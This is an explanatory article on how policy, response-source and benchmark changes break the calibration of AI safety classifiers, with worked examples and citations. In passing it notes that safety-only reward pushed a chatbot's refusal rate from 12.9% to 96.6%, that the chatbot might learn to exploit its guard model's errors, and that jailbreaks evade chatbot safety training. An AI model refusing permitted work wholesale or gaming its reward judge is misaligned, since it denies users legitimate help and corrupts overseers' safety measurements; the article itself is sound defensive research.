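# Distribution shift in AI safety classifiers: telling apart changes of policy, response source and benchmark

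## How a safety classifier scores content, and what calibration means

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels text as safe or unsafe under a content policy, the written or implied rules that define unsafe content. Companies that run chatbots use guard models to block harmful requests before the main language model answers them, and harmful answers before a user reads them. Most current guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples. A guard model usually also produces a score between 0 and 1, which operators treat as the probability that the text breaks the policy.

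A safety classifier's score can lose its meaning when the policy changes, when a different model writes the answers, or when the test data come from another collection. To understand how, we need to know how the classifier produces the score and what would make the score correct.

### What a guard model checks

In prompt classification, the guard model labels the user's message, and in response classification it labels the assistant's answer, with the message as context. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write the first task as estimating p(Y | X) and the second as p(Y | X, R), where X is the prompt, R the response and Y the label. The two labels can differ. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, give the example of a user who asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant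 that suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning.

Six guard models, or families of them, recur throughout this research:

- Llama Guard, from Meta, is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that takes the policy text as part of its input and handles both tasks, with a change of wording in the instruction.
- Aegis comes from NVIDIA, where Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, trained Llama Guard further on 11,000 examples of their own.
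- WildGuard, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built largely at the Allen Institute for AI, labels prompt harm, response harm and refusals with a single model.
- ShieldGemma is Google's family of three sizes; as *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes, it answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates one given rule.
- Qwen3Guard, the subject of the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), has a third label, "controversial", for content on which policies disagree.
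- gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents, is an open-weight model that reasons in writing about whatever policy a developer supplies.

A classifier's score for a response usually depends on the prompt too. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a single space, which no policy forbids. The original Llama Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62.1% after the safe prompts and 29.0% after the unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) attached the same 250 safe responses to safe prompts and then to unsafe ones, and Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points. The rate did not change for ShieldGemma, which uses separate templates for classifying prompts and responses.

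Researchers also use guard models as judges, because they can cheaply label which of a chatbot's answers to thousands of attack prompts are harmful. Rao and colleagues point out that a test for excessive caution needs a separate refusal label. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a refusal are both harmless, so a harm label can't tell them apart. The same model can serve as both judge and filter. When WildGuard screened the conversation, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training) fell from 79.8% to 2.4%.

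The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the reward when training a small chatbot. With safety as the only reward, the chatbot's refusal rate in its ordinary mode rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team measured refusals with WildGuard, and safety with WildGuard and a large Qwen model, because the chatbot might have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes. When a classifier is used as a judge rather than a filter, its errors end up in published safety figures or the next model's training instead of reaching a user directly.

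### From two tokens to a probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a logit, an unbounded number, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Llama Guard's instructions call for "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of output. Each is a single token, so the first token carries the score. Liu and colleagues set out the usual recipe, which keeps the logits z of the two label tokens, drops all the others and renormalises:

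$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If the logits are 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.6 for "safe", the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.82), or about 0.80. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 12.0 and 10.6 would give the same score. The operator treats content as unsafe if its score is above a threshold, often 0.5. Because the score is renormalised over the two label tokens, it could still be 0.80 if those tokens together held only 2% of the model's probability.

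ShieldGemma's formula is a variant for the tokens "Yes" and "No", with LL for the log-likelihood of each:

$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

A temperature T above 1 flattens the score, and a positive α pulls it towards one half. Google's team used T = 1 and α = 0 in its experiments, which reduces the calculation to the plain two-token version. Since ShieldGemma handles one harm type at a time, the team used the highest probability across all harm types as the overall score. This is a sensible way to rank texts, but the maximum does not always equal the probability that a text breaks at least one rule. For example, if two possible violations are independent and each has a probability of 0.4, the probability of at least one violation is 0.64, while the maximum is 0.4.

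Other guard models have a classification head, a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state into label probabilities without generating text. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard has two, one for the user's message and one for the response, and the response head produces new probabilities at every token. To avoid false alarms, the Qwen team flags a response only when two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial. This version can interrupt an answer midway, but its average accuracy is about two points lower than that of the generative version, which uses the whole response.

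A head fixes the list of possible labels at training time, while a generative model can take new labels through its instructions. A model with a head can still take the written policy as input. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a head to a guard model whose input includes the policy text. In the traditional method, as OpenAI describes it, the classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples.

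### Thresholds and ranking

The table below lists ten invented items, four of them unsafe, with scores from two imaginary classifiers. Prevalence is the share of items that are unsafe under the policy being applied, which here is 0.4. Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to the label it picks at a threshold of 0.5, so an unsafe score of 0.24 means a "safe" label with confidence 0.76.

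| Item | Correct label | Score from A | Confidence of A | Is A right? | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | 0.98 | 0.98 | yes | 0.96 |
| 2 | unsafe | 0.97 | 0.97 | yes | 0.94 |
| 3 | safe | 0.95 | 0.95 | no | 0.58 |
| 4 | unsafe | 0.93 | 0.93 | yes | 0.56 |
| 5 | safe | 0.92 | 0.92 | no | 0.54 |
| 6 | unsafe | 0.88 | 0.88 | yes | 0.52 |
| 7 | safe | 0.86 | 0.86 | no | 0.08 |
| 8 | safe | 0.84 | 0.84 | no | 0.06 |
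| 9 | safe | 0.24 | 0.76 | yes | 0.04 |
| 10 | safe | 0.18 | 0.82 | yes | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.5, classifier A flags items 1 to 8. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, here 4 of 8, or 0.50. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, here 4 of 4, or 1.00. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. At a threshold of 0.87, A flags only items 1 to 6, so precision rises to 0.67 and F1 to 0.80, while recall stays at 1.00. F1 therefore depends on the threshold as well as the classifier.

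AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Four unsafe and six safe items make 24 pairs. A scores the unsafe item higher in 21 of them, so its AUROC is 0.875. B has the same AUROC because it ranks the ten items in the same order. Many guard-model papers report AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. It also summarises ranking over all thresholds, but it depends on prevalence.

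A classifier can rank responses well and still have a low F1. On a set of paired safe and unsafe responses, Lek and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 90.9 out of 100 for the smallest ShieldGemma, but an F1 of only 26.2 at a threshold of 0.5. The model mostly scored unsafe responses higher than safe ones, but it gave most of the unsafe responses scores below 0.5. Google's own paper reports F1 at the best threshold for each test set, which gives more favourable results, but an operator without labelled data cannot find that threshold.

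### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give an example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, when a classifier predicts a label with confidence p, the probability that the label is correct should equal p, for every value of p.

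No finite test set has enough items at each exact confidence to check this directly, so researchers sort items into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of items, M is the number of bins, |B_m| is the number of items in bin m, acc is the share of correct verdicts in that bin, and conf is the average confidence in that bin. With bins of width 0.1, the calculation for classifier A is as follows.

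| Confidence bin | Items | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 6, 7, 8, 10 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.140 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 9 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.024 |

The ECE is 0.339, usually written in papers as 33.9%. A is overconfident in the upper two bins and underconfident in the lowest. Because the formula takes absolute values, the two kinds of error add up instead of cancelling, and readers cannot tell from the total which kind dominates.

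For classifier B, items 1, 2 and 7 to 10 have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1.00. Items 3 to 6 have an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.50. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.05. B ranks the items in the same order as A, but its ECE is about a seventh of A's. Real guard models can also rank content well without being the best calibrated. Of the 13 that Lek and colleagues compared, the largest Qwen3Guard had the best average AUPRC, but its average ECE was 13.8%, well above the 8.75% of their own model.

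A low ECE doesn't prove that a classifier is useful either. A classifier that gave all ten items an unsafe score of 0.4 would call them all safe with confidence 0.6 and be right about six of them. Its ECE would be zero, but it would miss all four unsafe items.

Guo and colleagues, who studied image and document classifiers, suggest how training can produce overconfident scores. Once a large network labels almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by raising its confidence. In one of their runs, error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

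### What depends on the score

Suppose that letting an unsafe item through incurs a loss of C_miss and blocking a safe one incurs a loss of C_block. Blocking has the lower expected loss when the probability that an item is unsafe exceeds C_block / (C_block + C_miss). If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, this threshold is 0.1. At that threshold, B flags six of the ten items, including all four unsafe ones, while A flags all ten. The rule is correct for calibrated probabilities, but A's scores are not calibrated.

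Some guard models produce scores that leave little room to set a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. By the time such a model reaches the verdict token, its reasoning has mostly determined the verdict. The model Na tested kept only about a tenth of its recall when its false-positive rate was held to 1%. gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons before giving a verdict, but Na did not test it.

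Human review depends on the score too. Pham and colleagues describe guard models as routers that block, pass or defer each item. Overconfident errors let harm through without review, and correct verdicts with too little confidence overload the review queue. They treat overconfident errors as the worse fault and penalise overconfidence more heavily in training. Suppose an operator sends every verdict with confidence below 0.9 to a reviewer. Under A, five of the ten items go to review, but two wrong verdicts (items 3 and 5) take effect automatically. Under B, four items go to review and no wrong verdict takes effect automatically.

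Abstention rules, under which the classifier declines to decide, work similarly. When Na's own guard model abstained on the least confident half of its cases, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Na credits calibration for this, but such a rule requires only that the model rank cases correctly by confidence. A fixed cut-off such as 0.9, which operators need to work out how many reviewers to hire, requires the confidence values themselves to be accurate. The choice of cut-off can also affect computing budgets. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first, then a more compute-intensive reasoning model on the content they flag. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

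### Three changes, with an example of each

A change of policy alters the correct label for the same text. The Aegis dataset has a "Needs Caution" category for ambiguous cases, which includes 148 of the 1,199 test items. Ghosh and colleagues trained one version of their guard model, Defensive, to treat this category as unsafe, and another, Permissive, to treat it as safe. An operator who moves from the stricter policy to the looser one changes the correct label for all 148 items from unsafe to safe.

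The response source (whatever wrote the answers) can change while the prompts stay the same. The Qwen team took prompts from the test set of BeaverTails, an existing collection of questions and answers, and gave them to reasoning models, which write long, informal working before they reply. Human annotators then labelled the new output. Meta, by contrast, trained Llama Guard on answers from its own Llama models.

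A change of benchmark replaces the whole set of labelled test items. ToxicChat consists of messages that people typed to an open-source chatbot, each with a single label for toxicity. OpenAI's moderation dataset has 1,680 passages from a crawl of the web, labelled for eight categories of harm. Those passages resemble neither a user's request nor a chatbot's reply, so when Google's team tested ShieldGemma on them, it entered each one as a model's response to an empty prompt.

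## What can change, stated as probabilities

One notation covers all three examples. Let x be a prompt, r a response to it, s the source that wrote the response, and y the correct label, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The joint probability of a prompt, a response and a label is then a product of three factors:

$$P(x, r, y \mid s, \text{policy}) = P(x)\;P(r \mid x, s)\;P(y \mid x, r, \text{policy})$$

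P(x) is how often each prompt arrives. P(r | x, s) is how likely source s is to answer prompt x with response r. P(y | x, r, policy) is the probability that the exchange gets label y, safe or unsafe, under the policy. For most exchanges this is 0 or 1, but it can lie in between where the policy is vague and careful annotators disagree. The product holds only if users send the same prompts whichever model answers them, and identical exchanges get the same label whichever source wrote the response.

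The classifier does not appear in the product. It adds a score f(x, r), and an operator who wants to rely on a score of q needs to know what share of the exchanges with that score are unsafe:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid f = q) = \frac{\sum_{f(x,r)=q} P(x)\,P(r \mid x, s)\,P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r, \text{policy})}{\sum_{f(x,r)=q} P(x)\,P(r \mid x, s)}$$

Both sums run over the exchanges that the classifier scores at q, and calibration requires the result to equal q. A change in any of the three factors on the right-hand side can break calibration, even if the classifier stays the same. Prompt classification doesn't involve the response, so only P(x) and P(y | x, policy) remain, and a new response source has no direct effect.

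### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers had names for such changes long before guard models existed, but they used them inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues collected the competing definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). Most authors took covariate shift to mean that the inputs change while P(y | X) stays fixed, but one paper defined it as a change in P(y | X). The survey proposed the definitions below, in which X is the classifier's whole input. For response classification, X is the pair (x, r).

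| Name | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(y \| X), the correct label for each input |
| Label shift | P(y), the prevalence | P(X \| y), what safe and unsafe items look like |
| Concept shift | P(y \| X), the correct label for each input | P(X), the mix of inputs |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues call label shift "prior probability shift". They also allow for cases where P(X) and P(y | X) change together, which they considered impossible to solve at the time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the same three types, but its definition of concept shift requires only that P(y | X) changes. This looser definition suits content policies better, because a company that relaxes its rules may also attract different requests.

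The 2012 survey links each type of shift to a causal direction. In fraud detection, the input determines the label, because whether there is fraud depends on the customer's behaviour. In medical diagnosis, the disease is the label, and it causes the symptoms, which are the input. Under the survey's definitions, label shift can occur only in problems like diagnosis. Moderation resembles fraud detection, since the text and the policy together determine the label. But something very close to label shift still occurs whenever people choose items by their label, as when a benchmark's builders collect 500 unsafe and 500 safe examples from traffic in which 2% of items are unsafe.

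Covariate shift and label shift can also overlap. If the policy gives every exchange a definite label, P(y | x, r, policy) is always 0 or 1. Adding more unsafe exchanges of the usual sort does not alter it, so the change fits both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this ambiguity by requiring that P(X | y) also change under covariate shift. A classifier still gives the same score to many different exchanges, some safe and some unsafe, and a change in that mix changes the probability that an exchange with that score is unsafe, even if every exchange keeps its label.

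Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset shift in machine learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, 2009) adds source component shift. Here the data come from several sources, each with its own characteristics, and the sources' shares change. Response sources fit this description closely. If an operator sends a share P(s) of its traffic to each model, then

$$P(r \mid x) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(r \mid x, s)$$

An operator who moves 30% of users to a new model changes the share of responses that come from each model. Replacing the old model entirely raises the new model's share from 0% to 100%. Storkey defines sources more generally, so they could also be languages, countries or groups of users.

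### Where the three changes fit

A policy shift is a concept shift, because it changes P(y | x, r, policy) but not the other two factors. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the idea to images, with a benchmark of 2,000 instances and 28 policy variants in which the same picture may be acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. A classifier that is not given the policy receives the same input after the shift, so its score does not change.

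A response-source shift changes P(r | x, s). Under a fixed policy the same text keeps the same label, so for a classifier that reads both prompt and response this is covariate shift. Prevalence usually changes too, because models differ in how often they comply with harmful requests. It would be pure label shift only if the proportion of harmful answers changed while the answers within each class read just like the old model's. That is unlikely, since models also differ in length, tone and format.

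A benchmark shift can change every factor at once. The new collection may have other prompts, answers from other models and labels from annotators with different instructions. It has usually gone through a filter as well. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat such selection as a cause of shift, which can produce more than one type:

- A filter that depends only on the label, such as balancing safe and unsafe items, produces label shift.
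- A filter that depends only on the text, such as removing long conversations, produces covariate shift.
- A filter that depends on both can change P(y | X) among the items that remain. If builders discard every item on which annotators disagreed, for example, borderline content vanishes and the surviving labels look more certain than they would in live traffic.

A drop in accuracy on a new benchmark is therefore not enough to identify the cause. The benchmark's builders may have written harder prompts, taken responses from a model with an unfamiliar style, or defined "unsafe" differently.

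### One classifier and three changes

Suppose a classifier gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1. Of 1,000 exchanges, it scores 200 at 0.9, and 180 of those are unsafe. It scores the other 800 at 0.1, and 80 of those are unsafe. Both scores are exactly right, since 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are unsafe. The prevalence of unsafe exchanges is 26%.

Now the company adopts a new policy that permits 60 of the 180 unsafe exchanges scored at 0.9. The texts and scores stay the same, but only 120 of the 200 exchanges (60%) are now unsafe.

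Alternatively, the policy stays the same and a new model answers the prompts. It complies with harmful requests as often as the old one, but 50 more of its harmful answers score 0.1 because their tone is neutral. Now 130 of the 150 exchanges that score 0.9 are unsafe, as are 130 of the 850 that score 0.1.

In the last variant, only the prevalence of unsafe exchanges changes, from 26% to 50%. Unsafe exchanges still score 0.9 with probability 180/260, or 69.2%, and safe ones with probability 20/740, or 2.7%. Per 1,000 exchanges, about 346 unsafe and 14 safe ones now score 0.9, and about 154 unsafe and 486 safe ones score 0.1.

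| | Exchanges at 0.9 | Unsafe share at 0.9 | Exchanges at 0.1 | Unsafe share at 0.1 | Prevalence | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 90% | 800 | 10% | 26% | 90% | 0.83 |
| New policy | 200 | 60% | 800 | 10% | 20% | 84% | 0.75 |
| New source | 150 | 86.7% | 850 | 15.3% | 26% | 85% | 0.74 |
| Higher prevalence | 360 | 96.2% | 640 | 24.0% | 50% | 83.3% | 0.83 |

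Accuracy falls by a similar amount in all three variants, so it's a poor guide to which change has happened. AUROC falls in two of them but stays at 0.83 when only prevalence rises, because safe and unsafe exchanges score as they did before.

Standard ECE understates how much the higher prevalence worsens calibration. Every verdict in the example has a confidence of 0.9, whether it is "safe" or "unsafe", so all 1,000 fall in one bin. The classifier is overconfident in its "safe" verdicts and underconfident in its "unsafe" ones, and these errors partly cancel within the bin, giving an ECE of 6.7%. Treating the two scores separately gives an average gap of 11.2 percentage points.

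An operator without fresh labels sees only the number of exchanges at each score. The new policy leaves these numbers at 200 and 800, so even the most careful monitoring of inputs and scores would not detect the change. The change of source lowers the number at 0.9 from 200 to 150. The operator could mistake this for a fall in prevalence to about 18.5%, which would produce the same counts, but the true prevalence is still 26%. More generally, *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Telling them apart requires a labelled sample or other evidence of which has occurred.

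The size of a visible change is also a weak guide to its importance. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on toxicity moderation, notes that a statistically detectable shift need not make a system less safe. But a small rise in abuse aimed at particular identity groups may matter a great deal, even if the inputs as a whole barely change.

### Correcting the scores for a new prevalence

If only prevalence has changed, a formula repairs the scores without retraining. Let p be the old score, π the old prevalence and π′ the new one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an exchange with a given score is unsafe are the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often unsafe exchanges receive that score than safe ones do:

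$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio alone. The new odds therefore have the same ratio with π′ in place of π, and dividing one equation by the other removes it:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Solving for the corrected score p′ gives

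$$p' = \frac{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p}{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p + \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}\,(1-p)}$$

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction for any number of classes. It requires each class to look the same in the new data as it did in training. In the example, prevalence odds rise from 0.26/0.74 to 1, so the correction multiplies the odds for every score by 2.85. As in the table, a score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 96.2% (the odds rise from 9 to 25.6), and a score of 0.1 becomes 24.0% (the odds rise from 0.111 to 0.316).

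The same correction fails after the policy change. Prevalence has fallen from 26% to 20%, so the formula multiplies all odds by 0.71, which lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.865 and a score of 0.1 to 0.073. The true unsafe shares are 60% and 10%, so the high score is still far too high, and the low score, which was right, is now too low. The correction raises the average gap between score and unsafe share from 6.0 to 7.4 points.

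No other choice of π′ would correct both scores, because prior correction multiplies all odds by the same number. The odds at 0.9 must fall from 9 to 1.5, while the odds at 0.1 must stay the same. The required corrections differ because the new policy changed the make-up of both classes. The share of safe exchanges scoring 0.9 rose from 2.7% under the old policy to 10% under the new one, because the 60 newly permitted exchanges joined the safe class and kept their high scores.

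Operators often don't know the new prevalence, so Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's scores. Their method starts with the old prevalence as its estimate, uses that to correct all the scores, averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, the method estimated 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true prevalence would have raised accuracy to 94.0%.

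After the policy change in the example, this procedure changes nothing, because the average of 200 scores of 0.9 and 800 scores of 0.1 is 0.26, the same as the old prevalence. After the change of source, it settles on an incorrect prevalence of 18.5% and lowers the score of 0.1 to about 0.067, although the true share of harmful answers at that score has risen to 15.3%. An operator who assumes label shift without checking can therefore make a classifier more confident that the harmful answers it misses are harmless.

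Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, found a similar contrast in a system that sorts users' requests by intent and declines those it is unsure of. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the precision of the old thresholds fell to 0.753. Reweighting by the exact new proportions restored it to 0.935, although the system then handled only 45.5% of requests. When the correct outcomes changed but the inputs did not, reweighting could not help because there was no change in the inputs to correct for. After a 5% shift of this kind, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved the share of requests handled. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system declined every request. The system was not a safety classifier, but the argument about inputs and outcomes does not depend on the task.

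### Other ways to divide the changes

Other researchers categorize shift differently, usually to suit the problem they are studying. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of models that judge whether attacks on chatbots have succeeded, distinguishes attack, model and data shift. Attack shift means that adversarial prompts produce distorted responses. Model shift means that a judge validated on one model's answers is used on another's. Data shift means that some topics are harder to judge than others.

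This division has no term for a change of policy, because the audit holds the policy fixed. Its annotators rated responses from 1 to 5 and counted 3 (partial compliance with significant caveats) and above as harmful. If the cut-off moved to 4, every response rated 3 would change from harmful to harmless, even though the attacks, models and topics stayed the same.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026), which presents a method for correcting and monitoring a deployed classifier, separates policy mismatch from traffic drift. Policy mismatch is the gap between the rules a classifier learned in training and the rules its operator wants. It can exist from the first day, whereas a policy shift happens at a particular time. Traffic drift is any change in the stream of prompts and responses. This division suits an operator, who sets the rules but has limited control over the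 traffic. It is too coarse for diagnosis because a wave of new attacks and a routine model update both count as traffic drift.

The distinction between background and semantic shift comes from Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They split a text's features into background features, which are independent of the label, and semantic features, which are not. Film and book reviews differ in background features, such as the words "movie" and "book", but use much the same words of praise. Semantic shift occurs when the semantic features change, for instance because a new class appears.

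The kind of change affects which signal detects it best. Arora and colleagues compared a classifier's confidence with a language model's measure of how unusual a text is. For a classifier trained on short film reviews, the unusualness measure detected longer reviews from another site with an AUROC of 97.9 out of 100, against 66.2 for confidence. When the change was to unseen news categories, confidence did better, at 78.9 against 60.2. Neither signal can detect a policy shift if the texts stay the same, because both are computed from the text.

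Work on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, comes closest to the first two factors. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separates prompt shift from response shift, in which the distribution of responses changes but that of prompts does not. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measures accuracy and ECE with shifted prompts, shifted responses and both. Neither paper's division includes a change in the preferences that define a good answer, which are the reward model's equivalent of a policy.

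| Term | Used by | Factor that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack shift | *A Coin Flip for Safety* | P(x) if the classifier reads the attack text, otherwise P(r \| x, s) |
| Model shift | *A Coin Flip for Safety* | P(r \| x, s) |
| Data shift | *A Coin Flip for Safety* | P(x), by topic |
| Policy mismatch | Sandoval and Topcu | P(y \| x, r, policy) |
| Traffic drift | Sandoval and Topcu | P(x), P(r \| x, s) or both |
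| Background shift | Arora and colleagues | P(X), in features unrelated to the label |
| Semantic shift | Arora and colleagues | P(X), in features related to the label |
| Prompt shift | *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* | P(x) |
| Response shift | *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* | P(r \| x, s) |

Attack shift has two entries because its classification depends on what counts as the prompt. The annotators in the audit read the original request without the attacker's additions, so for them the prompt had not changed and the attack was part of what produced the response.

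### Cases on the boundary

Suppose a benchmark's builders rewrite the annotator instructions between versions 1 and 2. The result is a benchmark shift, but part of it is also a policy shift, even if the published list of harm categories stays the same, because the instructions are the policy that annotators apply. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, counts malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, as long as the response shows an intent to comply. A revision that required working code would change many labels.

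Such clauses affect some classifiers more than others. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that agreeing to help with a harmful request is a violation even if the response contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers that had not been trained on this rule had recall about 12 points lower for it than for the rules they had learned. WildGuard, which had been trained on it, caught 91% of the violations.

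Labels can change even when the guideline doesn't, because annotators, and language models used in their place, can apply the same rules differently. If the labels on items that appear in both versions differ more than annotators usually disagree with each other, the revised instructions are the likely reason.

Suppose a model update changes how a chatbot refuses. It used to apologise and decline, and now it suggests a harmless alternative without apologising. The prompts, policy and prevalence are the same, and both kinds of reply are safe. Only P(r | x, s) has changed, so this is covariate shift. Scores may still change considerably, because tone affects judges' verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

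The scheme of Arora and colleagues is awkward to apply here because an apology could count as either a background or a semantic feature. It is a matter of style, which suggests background, but if apologies in the training data nearly always accompany safe responses, they are related to the label and count as semantic. The update breaks that relation without making the responses more or less harmful.

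The case gets harder if the new replies contain some real information. A reply that declines to explain how to make a poison, but describes in general terms how that type of poison works, may fall between "indirect refusal" and "partial compliance". If the old model never wrote such replies, the policy may not cover them, in which case P(y | x, r, policy) has no settled value until someone adds a rule. The source shift then leads to a policy decision, and a before-and-after comparison will mix the effects of the two.

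The last difficulty concerns classifiers that read the policy. Liu and colleagues omit the instruction text, C, from their notation for simplicity, but note that the full expression is p(Y | X, R; C). For Llama Guard, C includes the policy, as it does in the prompt templates that *DynaGuard* (2025) uses for ShieldGemma and WildGuard. If the policy text counts as part of the input, a policy change is a covariate shift, because the input changes but the correct label for each combination of policy, prompt and response does not. If only the prompt and response count as input, it is a concept shift.

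Both descriptions are correct, but the label of the exchange is the better test, because a policy's wording and meaning can change separately. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), an edit cut the permitted storage period for some data from 90 days to 30, so a request to store the data for 90 days went from compliant to non-compliant. Although the input contained the necessary information, the guard model still chose "compliant" over "non-compliant". Its separate safety verdict, however, correctly changed from safe to unsafe.

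The input can also change without a policy shift. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded a policy without changing its meaning and asked a DeepSeek model to judge an agent that had republished copyrighted health content. The verdict was "safe" under the original wording and a passive-voice version but "unsafe" under another rewording, although the correct label was the same throughout.

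Finally, a policy's meaning can change while its text stays the same. If a company's reviewers start to read "graphic violence" more strictly and nobody edits the document, the correct labels for the same input change. This is a concept shift under either description, and a classifier that reads the policy then has no advantage over one that doesn't.

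## The policy changes: the same content, a different correct answer

A single announcement can contain several kinds of policy change. On August 15, 2025 the developer Anthropic announced new rules for the use of its Claude models, in force from September 15. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) describes four revisions:

- A new section bans malicious attempts to compromise computers, networks and infrastructure. People may still look for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent.
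- The old rules broadly banned lobbying and campaign content. The new ones ban only uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters and campaigns.
- New wording on law enforcement replaces a confusing set of exceptions, but it permits and forbids the same things as before.
- Extra safeguards for legal, financial and employment uses, such as human oversight, now apply only when consumers see the output.

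The new cybersecurity section changes the correct label of some requests from safe to unsafe, except where the old rules already covered them. The narrower political ban changes ordinary campaign speeches from unsafe to safe. The law enforcement text changes no labels. Under the last revision, the correct label depends on who will read the output, which a classifier often can't infer from the conversation.

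### Which labels flip

The table below lists the main kinds of policy change and the new errors each causes if the classifier stays the same. Over-blocking means blocking content that the policy permits.

| Change | Labels that flip | New errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clause added | Safe to unsafe, where no older clause applied | Missed violations |
| Clause removed | Unsafe to safe, where no other clause applies | Over-blocking |
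| Severity line made stricter | Safe to unsafe, between the old and new lines | Missed violations |
| Severity line made looser | Unsafe to safe, between the old and new lines | Over-blocking |
| Exception introduced | Unsafe to safe, where the exception's conditions hold | Over-blocking |
| Definition reworded, same meaning | None | None, if the classifier doesn't read the policy |
| Whole domain policy replaced | Both directions | Both |

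When a policy changes how severe content must be before it is forbidden, an operator can sometimes adapt by moving the classifier's threshold, provided the score rises steadily with severity. Exceptions are harder to handle, because exempt content looks much like forbidden content and tends to get similar scores. In January 2025, Meta rewrote its rules on hate speech. Schneider (2025) reports in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that the new text explicitly allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy still lists sexual orientation and gender identity among the characteristics it protects from attack, so a classifier would need to learn a narrow exception to a ban that otherwise remains.

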